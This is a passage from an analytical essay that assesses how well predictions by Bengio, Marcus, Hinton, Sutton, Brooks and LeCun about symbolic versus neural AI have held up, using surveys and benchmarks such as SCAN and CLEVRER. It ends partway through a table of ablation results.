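Bengio wanted much of what symbols can do without a classical symbolic system. In the 2019 lecture, he listed what he hoped to keep from symbolic AI: recombining familiar ideas in new ways, dividing knowledge into small exchangeable pieces, and manipulating variables, instances and references. He thought hand-written rules did not learn efficiently from large amounts of data, connect their symbols to perception or cope well with uncertainty, and that they lacked a trained intuition to guide a search through many possibilities.

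The part of symbolic AI that Bengio wanted to keep is very close to what Marcus means by symbol manipulation. Marcus also allowed for neural networks that implement symbol manipulation, and distinguished them from networks that try to do without it. By that standard, Bengio's designs could count as symbolic, even though nobody writes the symbols. Their variable bindings are learned and usually approximate, whereas ordinary code binds variables exactly.

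This made Bengio's and Marcus's positions hard to tell apart when they debated in Montreal on 23 December 2019, twelve days after the lecture. Marcus had attacked deep learning on Twitter during the previous year, but *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, a contemporary news report, describes a civil conversation in which both accepted that the two camps should work together. Smith (2020), in *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI*, reported that they found common ground on hybrid systems and differed over terminology and history. According to Marcus, Bengio even talked about passing variables by name, a standard technique in some older programming languages.

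The argument about terminology continued afterwards. *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*, the organisers' page, lists five replies between 26 December and 1 January, including one by Marcus titled "The Deep Learning Pivot" and one by Bengio that gives his definition of deep learning. Marcus later told MIT Technology Review that Bengio had said in the debate that deep learning's only commitment was to be neurologically based. Under that definition, almost any success by a neural network counts as a success for deep learning, whatever structure the network contains. The definition favours Bengio's side as much as the broadest definition of a hybrid favours Marcus's.

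Bengio and Marcus also disagreed about how much prior knowledge to build in and whether Bengio's methods would be enough. In *Deep Learning for System 2 Processing*, Bengio (2020) argued that some priors are necessary, but that simple, general ones are useful in more situations. Marcus liked Bengio's proposals for learning causes and modules but thought that "stronger medicine may be needed", meaning his own four steps towards robust AI.

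Of the four claims, Bengio therefore made only the part of the built-in claim about structure. He thought that existing networks would not reach human-level reasoning just by getting bigger, which resembles the stall claim, but he expected better neural networks to get there. He expected structured networks to beat plain ones, which is different from expecting an added symbolic engine to help. He did not make the trust claim either. In July 2021 he published a paper with Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with him for work on deep learning. The Next Web's *Pioneers of deep learning think its future is gonna be lit* (2021) summarised the paper as arguing that neural networks would overcome their shortcomings without help from symbolic AI.

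### How the plan compares with later reasoning models

The first widely used systems that reasoned deliberately were reasoning models, language models that learn through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. They match Bengio's description of System 2 well, since they work slowly, one step at a time, and mostly in words. They also learn what to think about next, partly from rewards, as he had suggested in 2017.

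The architecture matches Bengio's proposal much less well. Reasoning models kept the transformer, with its soft attention, and did not need a separate causal graph or modules with their own memories. Many large models send each word through only a few of their sub-networks, which looks a little like competing modules, but the main purpose is to save computing power. Writing out reasoning in words forces some information through a narrow, discrete channel, but this isn't the strict bottleneck Bengio described, because a transformer can also use the numbers it computed for earlier words.

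So Bengio was largely right about the kind of processing that was missing, but too pessimistic about what the existing architecture could learn to do. He could reply that reinforcement learning on chains of thought is a new inductive bias, since his definition includes training methods and he called for new "training frameworks" as well as new architectures in the abstract of his lecture. That reading is fair, but it makes his prediction much weaker. Most of his work between 2017 and 2021 went into designing new networks, which turned out not to be necessary for deliberate reasoning.

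### Bengio's later proposals

Bengio still doubted that scale was enough, but he changed his mind about the most promising remedy. In *Yoshua Bengio*, a short forecast apparently written around the end of 2022, he said that "simply scaling up is not going to fill the gap" with humans. He blamed the way text generators were trained, which taught them to predict the next word rather than build an internal structure of concepts and relations. He also worried about systems that are confident when they are wrong, which is amusing in a chatbot but could kill someone in a self-driving car.

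His new hope was the generative flow network, or GFlowNet. It builds an explanation as a graph, adding one concept or connection at a time, and learns which additions lead to good explanations. It kept the consciousness prior's graph of concepts but relied more on training. It resembles a chain of thought, except that each step adds to a graph rather than to a text.

More recently, Bengio has promoted what he calls "scientist AI". Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence*, a report on a panel discussion, describes it as an approach that aims for honesty and reliability, and places it among alternatives to simply using more data and computing power. In 2019, he mainly wanted networks to cope with unfamiliar situations. His newer goals are closer to what Marcus wanted from robust AI, but he still pursues them by changing how AI is trained.

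## What did opponents predict, and which results could tell the two sides apart?

Most of the leading opponents agreed with Bengio that neural networks still lacked something important, but denied that the missing piece was a symbolic engine. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun expected networks to learn whatever symbolic skills they needed. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, expected general methods with enough computing power to beat built-in knowledge. Many results fit these predictions and Marcus's equally well. For example, both sides expected a Python interpreter to help a language model with arithmetic. A network that solves hard, unfamiliar problems without any tools is much better evidence, because only the opponents expected it.

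### Hinton's prediction

Hinton made the best-known prediction at a conference in October 2020. In MIT Technology Review's *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020), an edited version of the interview, he says that deep learning is "going to be able to do everything", but that this will take "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs". He gives the transformer as an example of a past breakthrough, and particularly wants new ideas about how large lists of numbers inside a network could carry out reasoning.

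He also wanted far larger networks and far more data. He estimated that the human brain has about 100 trillion connections, several hundred times GPT-3's 175 billion weights.

Hinton guessed that symbols exist only in the outside world and that the brain works on "big vectors", or long lists of numbers. He thought that people who believe in symbols inside the head make the natural mistake of assuming that, because we write in symbols, we also think in them. He still called the symbolic approach a perfectly reasonable thing to try.

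Hinton's prediction is as hard to refute as Marcus's remark that deep learning "may well" be approaching a wall. Hinton gave no date and no number of breakthroughs, so whenever a network fails, a defender can say that the next breakthrough has not happened yet. The clearest evidence against him would be a long period in which networks stopped improving at reasoning but hybrids did not.

### Pencil and paper

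Hinton had helped to work out this view of symbols more than thirty years earlier. In 1986 he, Rumelhart, Smolensky and McClelland published *Schemata and Sequential Thought*, a chapter in the *Parallel Distributed Processing* books, which did much to revive research on neural networks. The chapter is about how people can do logic and mathematics if their brains recognise patterns instead of applying logical rules.

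People use things like pencil and paper. Hardly anyone can see the answer to 343 × 822 at a glance, but someone who has learned the method can write one number above the other, see that 3 times 2 is 6, and write a 6 underneath. The new pattern on the page prompts the next step. Each step needs only pattern recognition, because the intermediate results stay on the paper. Rumelhart and colleagues called this "real symbol processing" and suspected that it was the main kind people can do.

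They thought that people later learn to imagine the page. For example, if all A are B and no C are B, someone can draw a circle for A inside a larger circle for B, put C in a separate circle, and see that no A are C. With practice, people can imagine the circles instead of drawing them. They can also talk to themselves, so that each sentence they produce becomes the input for the next thought, which is very close to a chain of thought in a modern language model.

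Rumelhart and colleagues called these ideas highly speculative. To illustrate them, they built two small networks that played noughts and crosses. One chose moves and the other predicted the opponent's replies, so the pair could play a game without an opponent.

Both sides now count tool use as a success, so the 1986 chapter matters for scoring their predictions. Lampinen (2026) argues in *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* that language models that write equations and run programs are doing what the chapter described, and that the symbols are useful tools but the intelligence is in the network. Marcus (2026), in a post on X in May, called AI companies' use of neurosymbolic tools "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for 30 years. He did argue for such tools, but people on the other side had described something similar in 1986.

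### The bitter lesson

Of the opponents, Sutton disagreed most directly with Marcus about built-in knowledge. In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (March 2019), he described a pattern he saw across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a system, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and eventually a simpler method that uses much more computing power overtakes the system.

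His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained expert knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

Sutton concluded that designers should build in only general methods for discovering things, above all search and learning. He gave space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries as examples of what to leave out. Marcus and Davis's recipe for common sense, published the same year, starts by building in some of these, so one of the two approaches must be a poor guide to building AI.

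But Sutton does not argue against all use of symbols in his essay. He recommends two methods, search and learning. A chess program that searches is manipulating symbols in the ordinary sense, because it applies explicit rules to explicit board positions. AlphaGo uses both methods and is also on Marcus's list of successful hybrids.

Sutton took a stronger line in 2025, when he told Nature that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", in an article Scientific American reprinted as *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* Even there, he seems to object mainly to crafting things by hand.

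A test of Sutton's bitter lesson would compare a hybrid with a neural network at increasing levels of computing power, to see whether the hybrid keeps any lead. A single comparison is not enough, because Sutton agrees that built-in knowledge helps in the short term.

### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied about a week later in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had moved to other parts of the work. For example, the convolutional networks that label images so well rely on a bias that people designed, and learning it from examples would take far more computation.

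He also described a network for self-driving cars that read a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit. People don't make this mistake, because they know stop signs are red. In principle a larger set of labelled images could teach a network the same thing, but people would have to put the knowledge into the images and labels. Brooks thought this was "just as much building knowledge in" as designing a part of the network to handle colour.

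His other objection was to the resources required. He estimated that a self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts for computing, compared with 20 watts for a human brain, and he thought any fair comparison should count all the resources a solution uses, including human work.

None of this shows that AI needs explicit symbols. But Brooks was right that saying "the network learned it from data" can hide a lot of human design, so it is important to ask where the structure came from.

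### Hurdles and walls

In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (2022), Jacob Browning and LeCun gave the clearest statement of the opposing case. They said that everyone in deep learning agreed that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols. The dispute was over whether designers had to build this ability in or a network could learn it.

Opponents thought that critics of neural networks kept mistaking temporary obstacles for permanent limits, and that symbolic reasoning was just the latest example. In the 1960s neural networks could not handle certain kinds of function, a problem that backpropagation solved in the 1980s. Later the obstacle was a lack of data and computing power, and after that the need for people to label the data.

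Browning and LeCun gave the example of asking the image generator DALL-E for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel. Sometimes it drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. Marcus would take such errors as evidence that the system does not understand how the parts of a sentence fit together. Browning and LeCun thought symbolic skill came in degrees, and that DALL-E had some but not enough.

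Opponents made two testable predictions. The first was that networks would keep getting better at symbolic reasoning as they learned from more kinds of data, built better models of the world and gained more working memory. This contradicts the claim that progress would stall without hybrids. The second was that a built-in symbolic module would make AI less human-like, because all reasoning would have to pass through an unnecessary bottleneck.

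Their objection to such modules was partly technical. Training by backpropagation depends on knowing how a tiny change in each weight would change the error. A symbolic rule often doesn't provide this information, because its answer stays the same until it flips from false to true. In June 2024, LeCun called the neurosymbolic approach "incompatible with deep learning" (Fortune, 2024). That goes too far, because a trained network can call a calculator without sending corrections back through it, and reinforcement learning can train a network to use one, since it needs only a score for the result.

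### Did opponents think scaling would be enough?

Belle and Marcus argue against the idea that "scaling is all you need", which Hinton did not hold in 2020 and Browning and LeCun explicitly rejected in 2022. Sutton came closest to holding it, but he was writing about search and learning in general, while scaling usually meant training larger networks on more text.

| Source | Would scaling be enough? | What else would AI need? | What would count against the prediction? |
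|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton, 2019 | Nearly, if it includes search as well as learning | General methods that can use more computing power | Hand-built knowledge keeps its lead as computing power grows |
| Hinton, 2020 | No | Several conceptual breakthroughs | Networks stop improving at reasoning for years while hybrids advance |
| Browning and LeCun, 2022 | No | Better self-supervised learning, models of the world and working memory | Networks stop improving at symbolic tasks, or a built-in module gives a lasting lead |

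Evidence that scaling alone is falling short is not evidence for hybrids, because Hinton could explain it as easily as Marcus could. If networks improved because of a new training method, that would count against the claim that they needed explicit symbols, but it would not show that scaling had been enough.

### How to score the claims

The built-in claim is that a system needs built-in symbols to reason well. The trust claim is that people can justifiably trust a system only if it has explicit symbols. One counterexample is enough to refute either claim, but no number of successful hybrids can prove either, because a plain network might have done the same job.

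Conversely, failures can't disprove Hinton's claim. One success is enough to show that networks can do a particular task, but when a network fails at it, a later one might still succeed.

The prediction of a stall can be tested by checking whether networks without explicit symbols kept improving at reasoning. It had no deadline, but on any normal reading of "soon", it would have failed if no stall had happened by the end of 2026.

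A fair test of the claim that hybrids have an advantage would give the hybrid and the network the same task and similar amounts of data, computing power and human effort. A single bad hybrid proves little, as an example from Lenat and Marcus shows. They asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in the capital of France into the logical language of Cyc. The result looked impressive at first, but according to Scientific American it contained many serious errors, including a statement that the date was touching the object. A symbolic engine could not have done much with that translation, but a better translator might have made the combination work.

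### Four places where symbols can enter

To decide whether a system succeeded "without symbols", we need to know where to look for them. They can enter in four places:

| Place | What happens there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Designers build rules or variables into the network, or make it part of a symbolic program | AlphaGo's search, which calls neural networks to judge positions |
| Training | A symbolic program produces the training examples or decides which answers earn a reward | AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system whose network learned from mathematics problems that symbolic software had generated |
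| Tools | The network calls outside software while it works | PAL, in which a language model turns a question into Python code and the computer runs it |
| Checks | Software tests the finished answer | Lean checks a proof that a model has already written |

A system can have symbols in several of these places. AlphaGeometry, for instance, also runs a symbolic engine while it works on a problem.

The built-in claim is mainly about design. If a plain network learns to reason because a proof checker rewarded it for correct proofs, the claim is wrong as worded, since training produced the ability. Someone who holds the looser view that progress needs symbols somewhere could still count this result as a success for that view, and could reasonably cite Brooks's point about training data.

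If a model can solve a problem only with a tool such as Python, its success is weak evidence of what the network can do alone. The simplest test is an ablation, in which researchers remove the tool and measure how much worse the model does.

A check on a finished answer normally contributes nothing to finding it. If a student solves an equation and the teacher confirms the solution with a computer, the student still solved it. But this changes if the system can try again. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in only 1% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is

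1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If a reliable checker picks out the correct proof from a model's many attempts, the two together nearly always succeed, even when almost every attempt fails. The checker is a large part of that system and should be classed as a tool.

Marcus (2026) raised this question in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, after OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results by an unreleased model in October 2026. He asked whether the model had produced its proofs in one go, with Lean checking them afterwards, or had gone back and forth with Lean. The answer matters because the proofs are equally correct in both cases but are different evidence about the network.

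The ordinary code that runs a neural network should not count as symbols, and neither should ordinary human writing in the training data. Browning and LeCun dismissed the question of whether such code makes a system a hybrid as semantics, and if it did, every neural network would be a hybrid. As for the writing, both sides expected networks to learn from text, and people also learn algebra from textbooks with no symbolic engine added to their brains.

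### A worked example with likelihood ratios

Some results are much more informative than others, and a likelihood ratio gives a way to express this:

likelihood ratio = probability of the result if the advocates are right / probability of the result if their opponents are right

Multiplying the odds before the result by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio near 1 means that the result hardly matters.

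In this example, the advocates' view is that hard reasoning requires explicit symbols, and the opponents' view is that a network can learn to do it. Someone starts out thinking the two views are equally likely. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the method.

| Result | Probability if advocates are right | Probability if opponents are right | Likelihood ratio | New probability that advocates are right |
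|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model does arithmetic well with Python | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 51% |
| Within several years, a network without tools solves hard, unfamiliar reasoning problems | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 8% |
| No network does so in that time | 0.95 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 70% |

The Python result barely helps to tell the two sides apart, because both expected it. Rumelhart and colleagues had described people doing arithmetic with external symbols, and Marcus had long recommended giving networks access to exact calculation. Success without tools strongly favours the opponents, because the advocates thought it very unlikely. Failure without tools favours the advocates, but less strongly, because opponents such as Hinton thought the necessary breakthroughs might take a long time.

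One real case of a network succeeding without tools would refute the advocates. Their probability of seeing such a result is 0.05 rather than zero because an apparent success might not be real. The answers might have been in the training data, for example, or the model might have had a tool that nobody mentioned. The more carefully researchers rule out such explanations, the closer this number gets to zero.

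The numbers also depend on which version of a prediction we score. Someone who holds only the weak version of the built-in claim, from Marcus's Noema essay, might put the probability of success without tools at 0.60, the same as the opponents do. The ratio is then 1, so the result can't count for or against the weak version. We should therefore choose the version before looking at the result.

We also can't multiply the ratios of closely related results. If a model passes two similar mathematics tests, the second pass is much less surprising than the first, so treating them as independent would exaggerate the evidence.

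Other kinds of evidence are harder to interpret. In 2024 a DeepMind system that worked in the formal proof language Lean reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2025 a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold. Lampinen takes this as a sign that removing the symbolic structure helped. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of that change, because the underlying models could also have improved in the intervening year.

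Evidence from inside the networks could be more direct. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) reports that modern networks show several properties that researchers traditionally took as signs of symbol processing in people. If training alone produced these properties, that would count against the claim that symbol processing must be built in, although Marcus could still say he was right that AI needs symbols.

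### What AI researchers thought in 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. AAAI (2025) received 475 responses, 67% of them from people who worked mainly in academia, and about 20% of the respondents were students. One question was about the "minimal percentage of symbolic AI techniques required for reaching human-level reasoning". The answers were:

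| Minimum share of symbolic techniques | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 25% or below | 38.2% |
| At least 50% | 61.8% |
| 75% or more (also included in the row above) | 24.8% |

Only slightly more than 55% of respondents, or about 260 people, chose to answer the questions on reasoning, so the 61.8% represents roughly 160 of them.

In answer to a separate question, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. This doesn't necessarily indicate support for hybrids, since Hinton in 2020 and LeCun in 2022 could have given the same answer. The Nature article combined the two findings, reporting that the vast majority thought neural networks alone would not be enough to match human intelligence and that most wanted a heavy dose of symbolic AI. The scaling question doesn't fully support the first claim, because a new kind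 of neural network would also go beyond current approaches.

A more basic problem with the question about percentages is that "50% symbolic" has no agreed meaning. It could refer to the share of code or computing time, or to how much the system's performance depends on symbols. A language model that spends 1% of its computing time running Python might fail completely without it, so two people imagining the same system could give very different percentages.

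The respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter Brooks chaired in the same report, warns readers to keep this selection bias in mind when interpreting its results. The bias probably affected the reasoning questions too, since 79% of those who answered them said reasoning was relevant to their research. People who work on symbolic reasoning may know more about its strengths, but they also have more reason to believe in it.

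Even a perfect survey could not settle whether symbols were necessary, because it would show only what researchers expected in early 2025. They might have given much the same answers either way, so in terms of the worked example, the likelihood ratio is not far from 1. The survey is useful mainly as evidence that Marcus's view was not fringe.

### Marcus's 2026 forecast about cost

In June 2026 Marcus forecast that neurosymbolic AI will be cheaper and need less data than large language models. This is separate from his claims between 2018 and 2023 that hybrids were necessary. A network might do everything a hybrid can but cost far more to run, and then the new forecast would be right even though the earlier claims were wrong.

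*Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) reports on an article Marcus wrote for the Financial Times that month. Marcus argued that companies were spending enormous sums on data centres to build nearly the same product, and that more efficient rivals could displace their expensive models. He compared the likely result to the airline industry, which has high costs and small margins.

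Scoring depends on what kind of rival takes over the market. Marcus also noted that more American companies were using cheap open-source models from China. These are language models too, so a takeover by them would prove him right about the business without providing evidence for neurosymbolic AI.

Some early evidence supports the forecast. The AI researcher Jiayuan Mao built a system that answers questions about objects in a scene, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A neural network recognises the objects, and a symbolic program works out the relations between them. Mao told Nature that a neural network alone would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the hybrid needed a tenth as many. With 7,000 examples, the hybrid reached 92%.

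Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a Tufts University robotics study that used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of pieces one at a time. A hybrid with a symbolic planner solved the three-block version 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best network that went directly from images and instructions to actions. The hybrid also solved 78% of attempts at a four-block version it had never seen, which the networks could not complete. It used almost 100 times less energy.

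These differences are large, but the Tower of Hanoi is an ideal task for a symbolic planner because its rules are simple and exact. Marcus concedes that the hybrid was built for this purpose and that people would like a general system that works out for itself what each situation requires. The comparison would also be more informative if it included a language model that could call the same planner.

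Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), went further and removed the neural network. Their program, AlexNot, searches for short programs that explain the examples in ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. It solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. They say it performs about as well as the top three entries in the 2025 contest and is more than 5,000 times cheaper, although those entries faced a different, private set of puzzles. Combined with the previous year's winning neural system, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

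AlexNot shows that symbolic search can be very cheap, but it solved only 13% of the puzzles, and solving most of them could cost far more. A fair test of the forecast would compare systems at the same level of accuracy on a wide range of tasks. It would also include the cost of the people who design the symbolic parts, as Brooks argued in 2019. Marcus's forecast would look right if general-purpose hybrids matched the best networks at a much lower total cost, and wrong if the cheapest capable systems turned out to be smaller or better-trained neural networks.

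## Did neural networks go on failing the tests cited against them?

Neural networks now pass large parts of three tests that critics once cited against them. They can use a new verb in familiar sentence patterns, answer questions about colliding objects and draw a horse riding an astronaut. On the fourth test, the computer game NetHack, hand-written symbolic programs were far ahead of neural networks in 2021, and language models were still a long way from winning in late 2024.

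How a network passed a test matters as much as whether it passed. If the same design passed once it was made larger, that counts against the claim that networks would stall. If it passed because of a new training method, that counts against the claim that structure must be built in. If researchers had to add structure to the network, the result supports Bengio's view more than Sutton's. And if the training data closely resembled the test, a pass may show very little.

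### SCAN and the verb "jump"

SCAN tests compositional generalization, which means handling new combinations of familiar parts. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built it from 20,910 short commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. The commands use only 13 words, and the answers only six actions:

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
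| jump thrice | JUMP JUMP JUMP |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |

Lake and Baroni tried 180 variants of recurrent networks, an older design that reads a command one word at a time. When they picked the test commands at random, the best network got 99.8% of them right, and a network trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93%. The networks could generalize well as long as the new commands were much like the ones they had trained on.

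The networks did far worse when the new commands differed in a systematic way. In one experiment, the training commands needed at most 22 actions and the test commands needed between 24 and 48. The best network got 20.8% right. Its score rose to 60.2% when Lake and Baroni gave it the correct length of each answer, so part of the problem was that it stopped too early.

In the best-known experiment, Lake and Baroni trained the networks on "jump" only by itself, but on the other verbs in every kind of command, including "run twice" and "walk opposite left". They then tested whether the networks could carry out commands such as "jump twice". The best network got 1.2% right. When they did the same with "turn left" instead of "jump", the best score was 90.3%.

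The two results differ because the action LTURN appeared in the training answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP only ever appeared alone. Marcus's network failed to copy 1111 for a similar reason, since none of its training answers had a 1 in the last place.

With 8 longer "jump" commands in its training data, a network got 38.3% of the others right, and with 32 it got 88.4%, whereas a person needs no such examples. Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks were not extracting rules such as translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x). They suggested two remedies, adding structure to the networks and training them on many related tasks, and both later worked.

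### Three ways to pass SCAN

The scores since then depend heavily on the method and on which part of SCAN researchers used:

| System | New verb "jump" | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best recurrent networks, 2017 | 1.2% | 20.8% |
| Hybrid with a stack machine, 2020 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-3 with step-by-step prompts, 2022 | At least 99% | 99.7% |
| Small transformer with meta-learning, 2023 | 99.8% | 0% |
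| Small transformer with 90 invented verbs added to training, 2026 | 93% | Not tested |
| Language models of 7 to 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on SCAN, 2026 | Not tested | 12% to 23% |

The hybrid came first. In *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2020), the neural network operates a symbolic machine instead of writing the answer itself. The machine has seven instructions, which read the next word, translate a piece of the command, put a piece aside on a stack or join pieces together. For "jump around right thrice", it can translate "jump around right" into 8 actions, then repeat them three times to get 24.

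The symbolic machine clearly helped, since a network with a learned stack and no symbolic machine did no better than other networks. But it was not enough on its own. Chen and colleagues also trained the system to sort words into categories, so that it would treat "twice" and "thrice" alike. Without the categories, only two of five runs reached 100% accuracy on the longer commands, and the other three got about 20%. In those three runs, the system could read "right thrice" as a unit, which gives 16 actions instead of 24.

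The training data could not correct this mistake, because "jump around right thrice" needs 24 actions and the training limit was 22. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) estimates that about 80% of the test commands contain this missing pattern, so the length test is largely a test of one unfamiliar combination.

The hybrid's success also did not carry over to every test. *Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine for Systematic Generalization* (2022) reports that the stack machine scored about 0 on PCFG, another test of new combinations. A different hybrid scored 100% on both tests. This supports the claim that hybrids can have an advantage, although researchers have to find the right design.

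Denny Zhou, who had worked on the stack machine, then helped to show that a language model could do nearly as well without any training on SCAN. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a version of GPT-3 eight examples of how to break up a command and 14 examples of how to translate one. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) shows how this works for "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model splits it into four smaller problems:

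1. look right
2. look around right
3. look around right thrice
4. walk twice

The model solves the problems in order, and each answer goes into the prompt for the next one. With this method it got 99.7% of the longer commands right, compared with 16.7% with ordinary prompts and 16.2% with a plain chain of thought. Earlier hybrids had trained on more than 15,000 examples.

The choice of model, and perhaps its scale, was part of the reason, since two other versions of GPT-3 scored 76% and 61% with the same method. But people also contributed a lot. SCAN's grammar has only 20 rules, and Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 translations to cover the meaning of all its commands. They had in effect explained the rules to the model, which then had to apply them. Brooks could fairly call this building in knowledge, even though it came as examples in a prompt.

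The model also used a symbolic tool, a small script that expanded its shorthand for repetition, such as "LOOK" * 2 for "look twice". The script made little difference, because the model could do the expansion itself with 99.7% accuracy after seeing a few examples. Some of its remaining errors were in arithmetic. In one case it correctly worked out that "run around right" meant four turns and runs, but then tripled this to nine instead of twelve.

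Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used a standard transformer but changed how it was trained. They gave it a long series of small tasks in which the meanings of words kept changing, so "jump" might mean JUMP in one task and something else in another. Because memorising meanings was useless, the network had to learn how to pick up a word's meaning from the examples in each task and combine it with others. This process is called meta-learning.

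This cut the error on new "jump" commands from 99.27% to 0.22%. In a separate test with an invented language, the network answered correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% for people, and made some of the same kinds of mistake. Nobody had added symbols or rules to the network, so these results are good evidence against the claim that designers must build them in.

The same method failed completely on SCAN's longer commands. Lake and Baroni explain that meta-learning works when it makes a new task resemble the training tasks, and that it does not automatically extend to kinds of generalization the network was not trained on. Marcus had made much the same complaint about neural networks in general, so the method's results only partly refute him.

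### More variety instead of more data

A simpler remedy also works for "jump". In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) used ordinary training on a transformer with only about a million weights, but added invented verbs, such as "pbexl", that behaved just like "walk" and "run". The network got about 3% of the new "jump" commands right with 10 invented verbs and 93% with 90. The training sets were about the same size, so the improvement came from the variety of verbs, not the amount of data.

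Moisio and colleagues found the same with sentence structure. In COGS, a test of converting English sentences into their logical meaning, phrases like "a cat on a mat" occur in training only as the object of a verb. The test then uses them as the subject, as in "The pizza in the oven burned." The network got 1.7% of these right, even after the researchers had added 60% more sentences of the usual kind to the training data. Adding other kinds of noun phrase, such as "a dog eating a bone" and "a mouse that walked", along with adjectives and plurals, raised this to 69.3%. With more verb tenses and two artificial kinds of phrase, it reached 92.4%.

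A likely explanation is that a network trained on only a few verbs can learn what to do with each one separately, but with almost a hundred it is easier to learn what the verbs have in common. The same may be true of larger language models, since more text usually brings more variety. Scaling could plausibly produce rule-like behaviour this way, although an experiment with tiny networks can't show that this happens in large ones.

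The result counts against the claim that networks need built-in structure, because the network itself didn't change. It counts much less against Marcus's complaint that networks need too many examples. People seem to need only one example of "jump", although they have also had years of practice with other verbs.

Without such help, small networks still fail. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports that two-layer transformers scored zero on "jump" throughout training. Larger models can also do poorly. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), Fu and Liu trained Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion weights on SCAN's shorter commands. Models trained to imitate correct answers got only 12% and 18% of the longer commands right. Adding reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the best score to 23%,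 hardly more than a tiny recurrent network had achieved in 2017.

These models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so their results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. But they show that pretraining on a huge amount of text doesn't guarantee success when the examples leave out an important pattern. GPT-3 had done far better in 2022 with a prompt that covered every pattern and a method for breaking commands into parts.

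SCAN is no longer a good test for large models. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave language models a few examples from SCAN and other tests and asked them to work out the rest. They warn that SCAN may have been in the training data, since it had been public for years. On COGS, with ten examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 36% right and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got 24%. Newer models have since overtaken both.

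### Questions about pictures and videos

Hybrids had an early success with CLEVR, a set of questions about pictures of simple shapes, such as "What is the shape of the object closest to the large cylinder?" NS-VQA, the example of Kautz's third type, answers these questions. *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (2018) lists three advantages of its design: it handles long chains of steps, needs little memory and computing power, and lets people check each step.

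*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (2019), from Jiayuan Mao and others, describes a system that learned from data both concepts such as "red" and "left" and how to turn questions into programs, which it then ran symbolically. Mao's figures support the claim that the system needs less training data than a plain network, but they also imply that a plain network can reach the same accuracy with enough examples.

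CLEVRER, which Yi and colleagues introduced in 2020, is harder. Its questions are about videos of objects that move and collide, and they cover what happened, why, what will happen next and what would have happened if, for example, one object had not been there. Networks could answer questions about what happened but did badly on the other kinds. Yi and colleagues' hybrid, NS-DR, did much better by passing the output of its neural networks to a hand-written logic engine.

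The hybrid soon lost its lead to Aloe, a neural network that Ding, Hill and colleagues introduced in *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (2020). Aloe beat the hybrid on every type of question. DCL, in the table, is a second hybrid from about the same time.

| System | What happened? | Why? | What next? | What if? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC (V+), neural network | 86.4% | 22.3% | 42.9% | 25.1% |
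| NS-DR, hybrid | 88.1% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 42.2% |
| DCL, hybrid | 90.7% | 82.8% | 82.0% | 46.5% |
| Aloe, neural network | 94.0% | 96.0% | 87.5% | 75.6% |

Aloe first uses a separate network, trained without labels, to divide each video frame into objects and represent each object as a list of numbers. A transformer then takes the objects from all the frames, together with the words of the question, and uses attention to relate them to each other. During training, the program also hides some of the objects, and the transformer has to predict them from the rest.

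Ding and colleagues ran ablations to find out which parts mattered, and the effect was largest on the "what if" questions:

| Change to Aloe | Score on "what if" questions |
|---|---|
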